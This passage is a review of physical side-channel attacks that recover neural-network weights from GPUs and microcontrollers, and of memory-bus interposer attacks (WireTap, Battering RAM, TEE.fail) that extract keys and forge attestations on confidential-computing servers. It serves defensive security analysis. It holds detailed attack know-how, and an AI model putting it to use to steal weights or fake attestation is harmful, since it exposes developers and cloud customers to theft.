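This experiment again used a Jetson Orin Nano, now at 920 megahertz instead of 625. The network had two layers, each with 32 filters of nine 8-bit weights, and the attack covered the 288 weights of the first layer. Each result that the Tensor Core wrote to a register depended on four weights, so the attacker also had to set three inputs to zero.

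Earlier attacks had predicted the power use of a single thread, one of the many parallel strands of work on a graphics processor. But Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 called warps, whose members move through the same instructions nearly in step. In this network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplied the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, and the warp wrote the 16 results at about the same moment. The team's warp-level model adds up the predicted bit flips for all of them:

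$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} HD(s_i, s_i'),$$

where $s_i$ is the old content of a register and $s_i'$ the new partial sum.

If the 16 results vary independently and contribute equally to the signal, an attacker who predicts only one of them treats the other 15 as noise. Predicting the sum of all 16 makes the correlation $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as large, which reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of about 16. Real results overlap and vary in strength, so the actual gain is likely to be smaller.

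*Kraken* also exploits the network's reuse of weights. An image filter slides across the picture and multiplies its weights by a new patch at every position, so one trace contains several moments that depend on the same weight. The team summed the warp-level predictions for two or three such moments and combined the corresponding measurements into one value before calculating the correlation. They call this a higher-order attack, a term from cryptography, where similar combinations help defeat countermeasures that randomise the data.

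The researchers recovered all 288 weights. The average number of traces is unclear because the paper gives it as both 300,000 and 100,000 in the same paragraph. In the best example shown, combining three moments ranked the correct value of one weight first after about 10,000 traces. Every active part of the processor they measured leaked some weights, though no single location necessarily leaked all of them.

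Horvath and colleagues contrast their average with the "millions" of traces that *BarraCUDA* required, but the earlier average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board was only 300,000. The improvement is therefore about threefold at most, and there may be none if the higher of the two new averages is correct. Matching the earlier figure on Tensor Cores at a higher clock speed is still progress, because these units do more work in parallel and newer models depend on them.

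The method cannot be applied directly to language models. A chatbot user can choose tokens, but the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so the user cannot set selected numbers in that list to zero. Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Core, where they could not determine the exact order of the additions.

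### A language model measured from a metre away

The *Kraken* team also made more exploratory measurements on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, an openly available language model from Meta with about a billion weights. This time the team left the card intact and placed an antenna 25 centimetres away, then 100 centimetres away with a sheet of glass in between.

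They describe this distance as the far field, the region in which radiation behaves like a wave travelling away from its source. A standard formula puts the boundary at

$$R = \frac{2D^2}{\lambda},$$

where $D$ is the size of the source and $\lambda$ the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimetres across and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, this is about one centimetre. The team caution that other parts of the card may be radiating. If a 30-centimetre stretch of it were, the boundary would be 1.5 metres away, and even the farther antenna would be inside it. Whichever name is right, the antenna received a signal without touching the card.

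The pace of the model's work leaked most clearly. Each generated token produced a visible burst of activity, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer. Processing more inputs together lengthened the bursts, though not in proportion.

The team then looked for information about the data itself in the signal. They compared recordings in which one value stayed fixed with recordings in which it changed at random, and tested whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain. They found such a difference for the input with 50,000 recordings, and for a single weight in the first layer with 300,000. This shows that the signal contains some information about a value, but the test doesn't recover the value, and the team did not read a prompt from the antenna signal. They had filled each batch with 32 or 128 copies of the same input, which probably made the signal easier to find.

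Finally, the researchers tried to identify weights in the three first-layer matrices that produce the model's queries, keys and values. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and had to find the last among 5,106 candidates. They recorded two million traces from a metre away through the glass, 500 for each of 4,000 different inputs. The correct weight ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key matrix and twelfth for the value matrix.

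These rankings are much better than chance, which would place the right answer among the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts. But the experiment identified only one weight outright, in a model with a billion, and the attacker had to know seven others already. Without those seven, the attacker would have to test up to $2^{44}$ combinations for each weight while keeping the rest of the sum constant, and the fixed token representations make it very difficult to keep it constant. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the leakage is "not yet practical", and that metal shielding would stop it at this range.

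They consider a more realistic target to be a model that a company has adapted from a public one with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief could download the original weights, which leaves far fewer to extract, but this doesn't help against a developer who has kept the whole model private.

### Exact recovery of one floating-point weight

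Most earlier attacks on floating-point weights recovered only approximate values. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used a profiled attack to recover all 32 bits of one weight. In a profiled attack, the attacker first measures how a device of the same type behaves with weights they have chosen, rather than assuming a simple relation between bits and power.

The device was a microcontroller running at about 7 megahertz. The network had only 67 weights, and the team targeted the first, which they had set to 1.43. They collected 50,000 profiling traces across 500 random settings of the whole network. They used these traces to calculate the average signal at five moments, and the typical noise around it, for each Hamming weight of the product. These statistical profiles, called templates, give the probability of a measured trace under any candidate weight. Adding the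 logarithms of these probabilities across traces gives each candidate a total score.

A 32-bit number has over four billion possible values, so the team narrowed the search in stages. They first compared 40,001 evenly spaced candidates between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of each product. They kept the six best regions, searched more finely around each, and then tested 22,550 exact values using all 32 bits.

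The remaining candidates included 0.715, 0.3575 and other values of 1.43 divided by powers of two. Halving a floating-point number changes its exponent but not its fraction bits, so these candidates resemble the 3 and 6 in the toy example. Here the exponent bits also leak, so the attack can distinguish the candidates with enough traces. With the traces in their original order, the attack wrongly chose $1.43/256$ until it had 446 traces. Across 100 random selections of traces, it found the exact weight 99 percent of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

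Those percentages apply only to this weight on this board. All 100 trials drew on the same 5,000 recordings, so they show how much the choice of traces matters, not how often the attack would succeed on other weights. Fillo and colleagues also used the same physical board for profiling and for the attack, and leave open whether templates transfer to another device. This matters for data centres because an insider's backers could buy the same model of accelerator to practise on, but the target would be a different chip.

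Recovering weights exactly may be less of an advantage than it appears, since Batina's copies lost almost no accuracy with approximate weights. Exactness could matter more in a deep network, where an attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far, so every error carries forward. A 2026 simulation of whole-network recovery has begun to examine this kind of scaling.

### From a laboratory board to a server

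With faster and more parallel chips, researchers have recovered less of each model.

| Experiment | Chip and clock speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers, up to 84 MHz | Close copies of whole small networks |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson boards, 625 to 920 MHz | Up to 9,564 of several million parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, close range | Jetson board, 920 MHz | One layer of 288 weights |
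| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, at a distance | Desktop card, about 2.6 GHz | One weight outright, with seven others known |

None of these studies used a data-centre accelerator. The Jetson Nano has one processing block and the Orin Nano has eight, while a data-centre chip has over a hundred. For large chips, *BarraCUDA* suggests scanning each block or covering the blocks with several sensors at once, but it does not test either method.

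Size is the most obvious difference. A model with a trillion weights is about a hundred million times as large as the part of EfficientNet that *BarraCUDA* recovered. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take 9.5 million machine-years. Better software and more hardware would shorten the analysis, and the same traces can be used to recover many weights, but the method would have to improve by several orders of magnitude before full extraction became a sensible way to steal such a model.

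Except in Batina's experiments, the researchers also knew the model's architecture in advance, and the *BarraCUDA* team studied the compiled program to learn the order in which the chip added its products. An insider might well learn the architecture of a hosted model, but a technician who can open the server does not automatically have access to the low-level code. Unlike a production server, the boards in some experiments also signalled when to record. Fillo's firmware, for example, raised an electrical signal just before the calculation began.

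Known inputs are harder to arrange on a shared service. A technician with an ordinary account knows their own prompts, but a busy server processes them together with other people's. In *BarraCUDA*, attacking a batch of 16 required few extra traces, but the researchers had supplied all 16 inputs. Other users' prompts would add activity that the attacker cannot predict.

Batching would probably weaken the warp-level model in particular. During decoding, the rows that share a weight in one Tensor Core instruction tend to belong to different customers, so the attacker could predict only their own rows. During prefill, many rows come from the same prompt, and a long prompt might fill the whole instruction with known values. It is therefore unclear how much batching would hinder the attack, and it would not hinder it at all when traffic is so light that the server handles one request alone. Operators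 batch requests for efficiency and don't promise that doing so hides anything.

Getting close to the chip is also difficult. Batina's team opened the packages of their microcontrollers, and the *BarraCUDA* team removed the heatsinks from their boards and cooled them with a fan. An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts would overheat quickly without its cooling system. Horvath and colleagues warn that even on a desktop card, removing the heatsink could damage the card or shut it down during the attack. In a data centre, a failing accelerator would also prompt someone to inspect it.

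A distant antenna avoids this problem, but in a data centre it would have other cards' signals to contend with. The RTX 4090 was the only card under test, whereas a server may hold eight accelerators of the same type, with more servers above and below it in the rack. Identical chips running the same model emit at similar frequencies, so tuning the receiver would do little to separate them. The metal of the server case and rack would also weaken the signal, and a test through glass is a poor guide to how much.

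## Simulations of how far weight recovery scales

Some of the difficulty in these experiments comes from measurement, such as background noise and signals that drift over time. The rest comes from the neural network's arithmetic and would remain even with perfect equipment. To study the arithmetic alone, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, ran the whole attack in software. They gave a simulated attacker a perfect signal and tested whether it could recover every layer of a trained network, which to their knowledge nobody had done on a real device.

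### An attacker with a perfect signal

The main target was a published image classifier with about 550,000 weights in eight layers, which sorts small pictures into ten classes with 84.45 percent accuracy. The team ran pictures through it, calculated every partial sum, and recorded the exact value that the Hamming-weight or Hamming-distance model predicts for each one. They used these lists of whole numbers in place of power traces.

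The simulated attacker then used correlation power analysis to recover the weights one at a time, choosing each from about 35,000 values between −5 and 5. The attacker used the weights already recovered to calculate later sums and layers, so an early mistake could make later guesses wrong.

The attacker also knew the network's exact architecture and didn't have to recover the parameters of its normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers. A real attacker might not have these advantages.

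For comparison, the team simulated the same attack on AES, the standard cipher for protecting stored files and web traffic. The attack recovered the entire AES key from fewer than ten traces, but even with 150,000 traces it couldn't recover all the weights of the eight-layer network exactly.

### Less variety in deeper layers

Correlation power analysis only works if the known input varies, because feeding a chip the same number every time produces the same signal and leaves nothing to correlate. An input that is always zero is worse, because the product is zero whatever the weight is.

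An image classifier reduces this variety. It has to turn thousands of brightness values into one of ten labels, so its layers gradually discard detail that doesn't affect the label. Two different photographs of cats produce increasingly similar numbers in later layers. The activation function ReLU also replaces every negative number with zero. Ciphers do the opposite, because their designers want the output to look random. The AES attack is also easier because it targets the first round of the cipher, where each of the 16 key bytes is combined with a known input, so the attacker never has to work through later rounds.

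The team found that untrained networks are a poor substitute for trained ones. When they filled the same architecture with random weights between −5 and 5, as in the *BarraCUDA* experiments on Jetson boards, the numbers grew too large for the format to hold. With another common way of choosing random weights, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, while the attack got much further into the trained network.

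This contradicts a prediction in *BarraCUDA*, where Horvath and colleagues wrote that attacking more layers should not require more traces, because their method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. Three of that paper's authors also worked on the simulation.

Random pixels gave the highest error rates in nearly every layer, while realistic pictures gave much lower ones, probably because they produce more varied values deep in the network. An attacker with an ordinary account on a hosted service could easily send realistic inputs.

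Realistic pictures were not enough to recover the weights of larger networks, because the input is nearly always zero at some of the positions where an image filter applies a weight. The team therefore let the attacker choose, for each weight, the position where the input took the most distinct values. On VGG-11, an 11-layer network, the attack failed with 40,000 traces when the position was fixed. When the attacker could choose the positions, the same number of traces produced a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 92.78 percent.

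### Different weights with the same sum

The simulated networks use half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, ten of them for the fraction. It can represent only certain numbers, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. The chip rounds every result to the nearest number the format can represent.

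Suppose the secret weight is 0.5 and the input is 1. The next larger weight that half precision can represent is 0.50048828125. The chip adds the product of weight and input to a running total, and the attacker tries to tell from the new total which weight the chip used.

| Running total before | Candidate weight | Exact sum | Sum the chip stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.50048828125 | 8.50048828125 | 8.5 |
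| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.50048828125 | 0.75048828125 | 0.75048828125 |

With a running total of 8, both candidates leave identical bits in the register, so an attacker couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect measurement of it. All 25 half-precision weights from 0.49609375 to 0.50390625 give 8.5. With a running total of 0.25, the gaps between representable values are 16 times narrower and the two sums differ. To identify the weight, the attacker therefore needs traces in which the running total is small.

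Such traces become rare towards the end of a long sum. The filters in the eight-layer network add up as many as 1,152 products, and the running total tends to grow along the way. When the total is more than about a thousand times as large as the new product, adding the product usually doesn't change it. Qaiss and colleagues compared each true weight with whichever neighbouring value was harder to distinguish from it. For the first weight in a sum, the two values gave the same result for about 25 percent of inputs, because multiplication also involves rounding. The share was about 50 percent for the second weight and approached 100 percent for the last weights in long sums.

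Even when two sums differ, they can contain the same number of ones. This affects the Hamming distance less than the Hamming weight, so the attack needed fewer traces when the simulated chip leaked bit changes. AES has no rounding, and by design a small change to the key changes the result unpredictably, so wrong guesses quickly stand out.

### How the number of traces grows

The team mostly measured success by whether the copy classified pictures as accurately as the original. These are their results for a noise-free signal that follows the Hamming distance, with the AES attack for comparison:

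| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (first round only) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

Depth seems to limit weight recovery more than size does. VGG-11 has about 18 times as many weights as the small classifier but needed only four times as many traces. ResNet-18 is barely larger than VGG-11 but nearly twice as deep, and its extraction failed even with ten times as many traces.

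Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Going from 8 layers to 11 quadrupled the number, an increase of about 1.6 times per layer. At that rate ResNet-18 would need about two million traces, so the failure to recover its weights with 200,000 is consistent with the trend but doesn't confirm it.

Results for individual layers are also uneven. In VGG-11, the second, third, fourth and fifth layers required 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 traces. A working copy of the whole network needed no more than 20,000, although the eleventh layer alone would have needed 320,000 if the requirement had kept doubling with each layer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a copy can work well with some wrong weights. In the small classifier, the last layer was one of the easiest to recover.

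### Why an approximate copy is easier

The attacker needed 5,000 traces to make an equally accurate copy of the small classifier, but 150,000 were too few for an exact copy. Much of this difference comes from rounding. If two possible values for a weight nearly always give the same sum, the attacker struggles to tell them apart, but choosing the wrong one barely changes the network's answers.

Other parts of the network also remove errors. ReLU turns the correct number and the erroneous one into zero if both are negative. When the team changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount in one test, the altered and original running totals became identical within a few additions more than 80 percent of the time. Mistakes in early weights therefore do less damage to later guesses than one might expect. A few weights cannot be recovered because their input is always zero, but for the same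 reason they have no effect on the answer.

A more serious error is recovering a filter's weights with the wrong sign. If all the inputs to a filter are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every sum. In binary, that changes one bit and shifts the predicted signal by a constant, which does not affect the correlation. Such errors reduced the accuracy of the copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces. In the last layer they are easy to repair, because they make the copy fail consistently on one class of pictures, and a few labelled examples are enough to reveal which one.

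The team also used the approximate copies to create adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. Examples made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original about as often as those made with an exact copy. Neither this test nor the accuracy test shows whether a copy would match the original on unusual inputs, or how much error a language model could tolerate over a long answer, where one different token can change everything that follows.

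An attacker who recovers only the early layers can still use them. The team kept the recovered layers, replaced the others with untrained ones, and trained the combined model on labelled images. The more layers the attack had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that this combination of leakage and training is the realistic goal. He suggests that attackers look for coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or how many are zero, and learn the rest from data. He concedes that attackers may not have the data, which is a serious obstacle for a model whose developer keeps its training set private.

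### Adding realistic noise

All of these results assume a perfect signal. When the team added random noise to the small classifier's traces, recovering a working copy took about a hundred times as many. At a noise level of 4, where 1 corresponds to a single bit flip, 200,000 traces were enough. At 8 the attack needed 400,000, and at 16, 800,000 were too few. The paper calls this growth exponential, but three results are too few to establish that. If the attack only had to average out the noise, it would need four times as many traces each time the noise doubled.

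The team estimated a realistic noise level by simulating the *BarraCUDA* experiment and adjusting the noise until their results resembled those from the real board. The best match was a noise level of 850, more than 50 times the largest possible signal, because a 16-bit register can flip at most 16 bits at once.

To match the original experiment, the team calculated each guess in this calibration from the true values of earlier weights and inputs, which made the attack easier. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered about 86 percent of the weights in the first layer of a randomly initialised EfficientNet and 76 percent in the second.

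They then repeated the attack on a trained EfficientNet, using realistic pictures and only the values the attacker had recovered. The same number of traces gave the exact value of just 33.9 percent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second. Fully recovering even the first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces. These percentages exclude near misses, so they may understate the copy's quality, but with so few exact matches in the second layer there is little reason to expect a working network.

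The noise estimate comes from one small board, and a data-centre accelerator could be noisier or quieter. The simulated attacker also used only one moment per weight, whereas the *Kraken* experiments combined several. Better use of each trace could reduce the number of traces needed, but the reduction would have to be very large for the attack to reach the deeper layers.

### When only the fine-tuned weights are secret

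In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues suggest public models adapted with LoRA as a more realistic target, because only the added weights are secret. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to an original weight matrix $W$ the product of two much smaller matrices,

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a typical inner dimension of 8, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights. The *BarraCUDA* analysis required five minutes per weight. At that rate, one computer would need about 160 years to recover $W$ and about 228 days to recover $B$ and $A$.

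This greatly reduces the computing work, but it may not reduce the number of traces much. In the simulations that number depended mainly on depth, and developers usually add LoRA weights throughout a model. The public weights are already a good approximation of the adapted model, so the attacker can now estimate the inputs to every layer from the start, though those inputs are no more varied than before.

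The attack also depends on how the operator runs the model. Some operators keep $A$ and $B$ separate so that many customers can share one base model. The chip then processes the small matrices separately, and each sum involving $B$ has only eight terms, so a large running total is less likely to hide a weight. Other operators add $BA$ to $W$ in advance to avoid extra work on every request. The chip then handles only the combined weights, and an attacker has to detect small changes in large numbers. An approximate copy is worth much less here, because the public model already is one and the attacker needs the small differences that rounding tends to hide.

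Nobody has yet reported using a physical side channel to recover LoRA weights, the added weights that engineers call an adapter. The *Kraken* measurements on a language model tested individual weights of the public model itself. There are also easier ways to copy an adapter, without access to the hardware. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes copying the adapters of image models by sending the models computer-generated pictures and training on their answers. *VeilTune* (2026) reports an attack on three systems that fine-tune a company's model on someone else's data while hiding the model from the data's owner. The data owner could still build a copy of the adapter from results that the systems revealed during training.

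The argument is therefore relevant to companies that adapt open models, although a physical attack would rarely be the cheapest way to rob them.

### What remains unknown about large language models

None of the simulated networks was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Qaiss and colleagues note that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, has 96 transformer layers, and PaLM, with 540 billion, has 118. They consider their techniques unlikely to work at that scale, which is a reasonable judgement but not one based on measurement. The trend of traces growing by a factor of 1.6 per layer comes from two small image classifiers, so it can't support an estimate for 96 transformer layers, especially since each contains several matrix multiplications. Extending the trend that far would give more than $10^{21}$ traces.

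The two obstacles may also be weaker in a language model. A classifier with ten labels can discard nearly everything about a picture, but a language model has to keep enough information to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Its deeper layers may therefore keep more variety.

Rounding may also matter less. The language model in the *Kraken* experiment multiplied 16-bit numbers but kept its running totals in 32 bits. A 32-bit total can hold the product of two such numbers exactly, and rounding at a running total of 8 would no longer erase the difference between neighbouring weights near 0.5. Models that use whole numbers could avoid this rounding entirely, but Qaiss and colleagues leave that case to future work. However, Tensor Cores combine several weights before writing a result to a register, a complication the simulation didn't include.

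Computing cost is a more dependable obstacle, because it increases with the number of weights regardless of the quality of the traces. The unsuccessful attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth over $5,000. At the same cost per weight, analysing a model with a trillion weights would cost more than $450 million, even with a perfect signal. Rakin puts the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. Better software could reduce the cost of the analysis, but using more traces would raise it.

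The simulation also tested only one way of using a physical signal. Its attacker saw the number of ones or bit changes in each sum, without noise, but a real signal may contain other information. The profiled attack by Fillo and colleagues, for example, uses measurements from several moments in each multiplication to learn how a particular type of chip behaves. Coqueret and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic signals to find out which ReLU units were active and then calculated the weights.

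These obstacles do not protect the encryption key either, which RAND considers the more likely target of a side-channel attack. Real encryption hardware is noisy and often has countermeasures, so an attack on it would need many more traces than the ten used in the simulation, but that number would not grow with the size of the model.

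## Demonstrated attacks on encrypted server memory

In 2025 two academic groups showed how cheaply someone with access to an opened server can extract cryptographic keys from it. Their three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all used an interposer on the server's memory. Nobody used these attacks to steal a model's weights, but TEE.fail showed a chatbot application running with no protection while still passing the security checks meant to prove that it was protected. The attack exploits the way a protected virtual machine and a GPU establish trust in each other.

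### How a virtual machine shares secrets with a GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a customer's entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. An encryption engine inside the processor encrypts data the machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The processor uses a separate key for each virtual machine and never exposes it to the host's operating system. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program in an area called an enclave.

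A GPU is outside this boundary, so it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Anyone with access to the PCIe link could intercept data passing between the GPU and the virtual machine. Nvidia extended the protection to its GPUs with the H100, but published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 analysis by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They used a server with AMD processors and H100s.

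When the GPU starts, its security processors check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and both sides derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two of these keys are for the copy engines, which move large amounts of data in and out of the GPU.

To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it with one of these keys and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. The copy engines change a counter with every message, so the same data is encrypted differently each time it crosses the link, and an attacker cannot replay an old message.

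Without the protection, an administrator on the host could read and change the GPU's settings directly. Gu and colleagues tested how much of that access remained with the protection on by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area. They found that 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these positions are for.

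The customer also needs proof that the GPU is genuine. Nvidia builds a permanent identity key into each chip, and the chip uses it to certify a second key that signs attestation reports. A report contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and configuration. Software in the virtual machine verifies the signatures, checks with Nvidia that none of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the records with Nvidia's reference values. If all the checks succeed, the customer can use the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a study of the generation after the H100, describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after these checks succeed.

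A remote customer therefore has two reports to check, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU, before sending a prompt or the key to the weights. The virtual machine handles both secrets before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On H100 servers, Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted for speed, so an insider with physical access who could tap the connection would not have to break any encryption. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

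### What remains visible on the link

Gu and colleagues found six routes data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and checked what someone controlling the host could see or change on each.

| Route | Protected | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| Small memory transfers through the GPU's control processor | Contents | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
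| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A counter that moves when an error occurs |
| Shared memory management | Nearly all instructions and progress signals | The queue and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Erasing of freed memory | Instructions against tampering | The instructions themselves, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA, the software that runs the model's calculations | Probably everything sensitive | Unknown |

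The exposed items describe the GPU's activity rather than the data it processes. An attacker can identify the type of some longer management commands with high accuracy from the message length alone. In the timing test, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. An attacker might infer from these clues what kind of work the GPU is doing, but the team did not recover any prompts, weights or model architectures from them.

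More seriously, an attacker could change the queue positions to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder management commands, although they could not write new ones. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this metadata and making transfer times more uniform. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

The weights and prompts travel by the CUDA route, which the team could examine least because Nvidia's software is closed-source. They saw the software request encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts user data before sending it. This is very likely, since the rest of the design would be pointless otherwise, but outsiders still have to rely on Nvidia's assurance.

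### Why repetition shows through memory encryption

Data in the virtual machine's private memory has weaker encryption than data crossing the link. The memory engines of Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext $c$ depends only on the key $k$, the physical address $a$ and the value $v$:

$$c = E_k(a, v).$$

As long as the key stays the same, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In this toy example, a program stores a series of yes-or-no answers. An observer can see the address and one of the two ciphertext columns, depending on the type of encryption, but not the values.

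| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a changing counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 7F2C | 90B3 |
| 2 | A | no | 19E0 | 4D1A |
| 3 | A | yes | 7F2C | E872 |
| 4 | A | yes | 7F2C | 2C5F |
| 5 | B | yes | C4A6 | 76D9 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that the first, third and fourth answers are the same and the second is different. If they learn from another source that the first answer was "yes", they can read all four. The fifth remains secret because it is at a different address. With a changing counter, the ciphertext doesn't repeat, so the observer learns none of this.

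Real processors encrypt 128 bits at a time, and 128 random bits have far too many possible values to list. Repetition helps an attacker when a program stores one of only a few values, chosen according to a secret. Software that signs messages does this with parts of its secret key. Programmers often write such software to take the same time whatever the key is, which defeats a timing attack, but the stored values still repeat.

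Model weights are a worse target. A 128-bit block holds eight 16-bit weights, which do not change while the service runs. Someone watching the block therefore sees the same ciphertext throughout and learns only that the weights have not changed. The numbers a model calculates from its weights do change, so an indirect attack may be possible. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights through ciphertext side channels. For large models, however, most of those calculations take place on the GPU, and their results never reach the CPU's memory.

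Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided the problem by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger method would slow them down severely. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, noting that Intel has already discontinued the personal-computer version, partly for performance reasons.

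### Three attacks on the memory bus

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues tracked the unencrypted addresses in memory traffic to learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, that paper is also the source of an often-cited equipment cost of around $170,000. The newer attacks cost a tiny fraction of that and also recover secrets from the encrypted contents of memory.

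| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Method | Passive: records encrypted traffic | Active: redirects memory addresses | Passive: records encrypted traffic |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access | Direct access to the memory hardware | Limited access to the motherboard | Direct access to the memory hardware, plus control of the operating system's kernel |
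| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Key for forging SGX attestations | Reading and writing of protected memory | Key for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a dictionary of repeated ciphertexts to obtain an attestation key in under 45 minutes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They then tested the consequences on four blockchain networks whose members contribute their own servers. On one test network, a forged attestation was enough to obtain the secret that protects its encrypted transactions.

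Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the memory instead of only observing it. Its interposer behaves normally at first but later "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy, which still decrypts correctly at its original address because the encryption is deterministic.

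The Leuven researchers had already published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which KU Leuven reports Intel and AMD fixed in software. Checking at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory location does not detect the new device, because it starts redirecting addresses only afterwards. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, and they published everything needed to build the interposer. Someone who wants to repeat the attack on a DDR4 server can therefore use the published design.

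TEE.fail matters more for current AI servers because it works on DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested recent processors from both companies and extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine with every security update installed, using observations of only one signing operation. Their interposer could monitor only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels. This is one reason they also needed control of the kernel, which let them influence where the relevant data went.

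AMD had tried to prevent attacks of this type with ciphertext hiding, which stops a host administrator from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It does not stop someone from recording the traffic on the wires. The team used such recordings to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside an AMD virtual machine.

They did not extract AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's key is vulnerable because Intel keeps it in main memory. AMD's key has a different weakness on at least one older generation of processors, "Milan". *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the key from those chips.

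Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The attacker can remove the equipment afterwards because the stolen key continues to work. An insider would probably need more than three minutes for the whole job, because putting a device under a memory module normally requires switching the server off, and the customer's work would have to move elsewhere or stop. But technicians routinely replace faulty memory, so an interruption would not necessarily look suspicious.

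The attacker needs control of the host's kernel as well as physical access, so an attack at a large provider may take two people, an insider who can reach the hardware and a host administrator, or one insider with stolen credentials. The researchers had both kinds of access because they used their own machines. They copied the set-ups of real services but did not attack those services, so the experiments did not test whether guards, cameras or monitoring software would have caught them.

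### Passing off an unprotected model as protected

The extracted Intel key certifies other keys, so the researchers used it to approve their own signing keys. They could then sign any report they liked, on any processor, and it would pass a customer's check against Intel's certificates.

The customer also expects a report from an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues obtained a genuine report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They said the attack did not require them to own a GPU. It worked because the report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. The report proves that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but not that this GPU is processing the customer's data.

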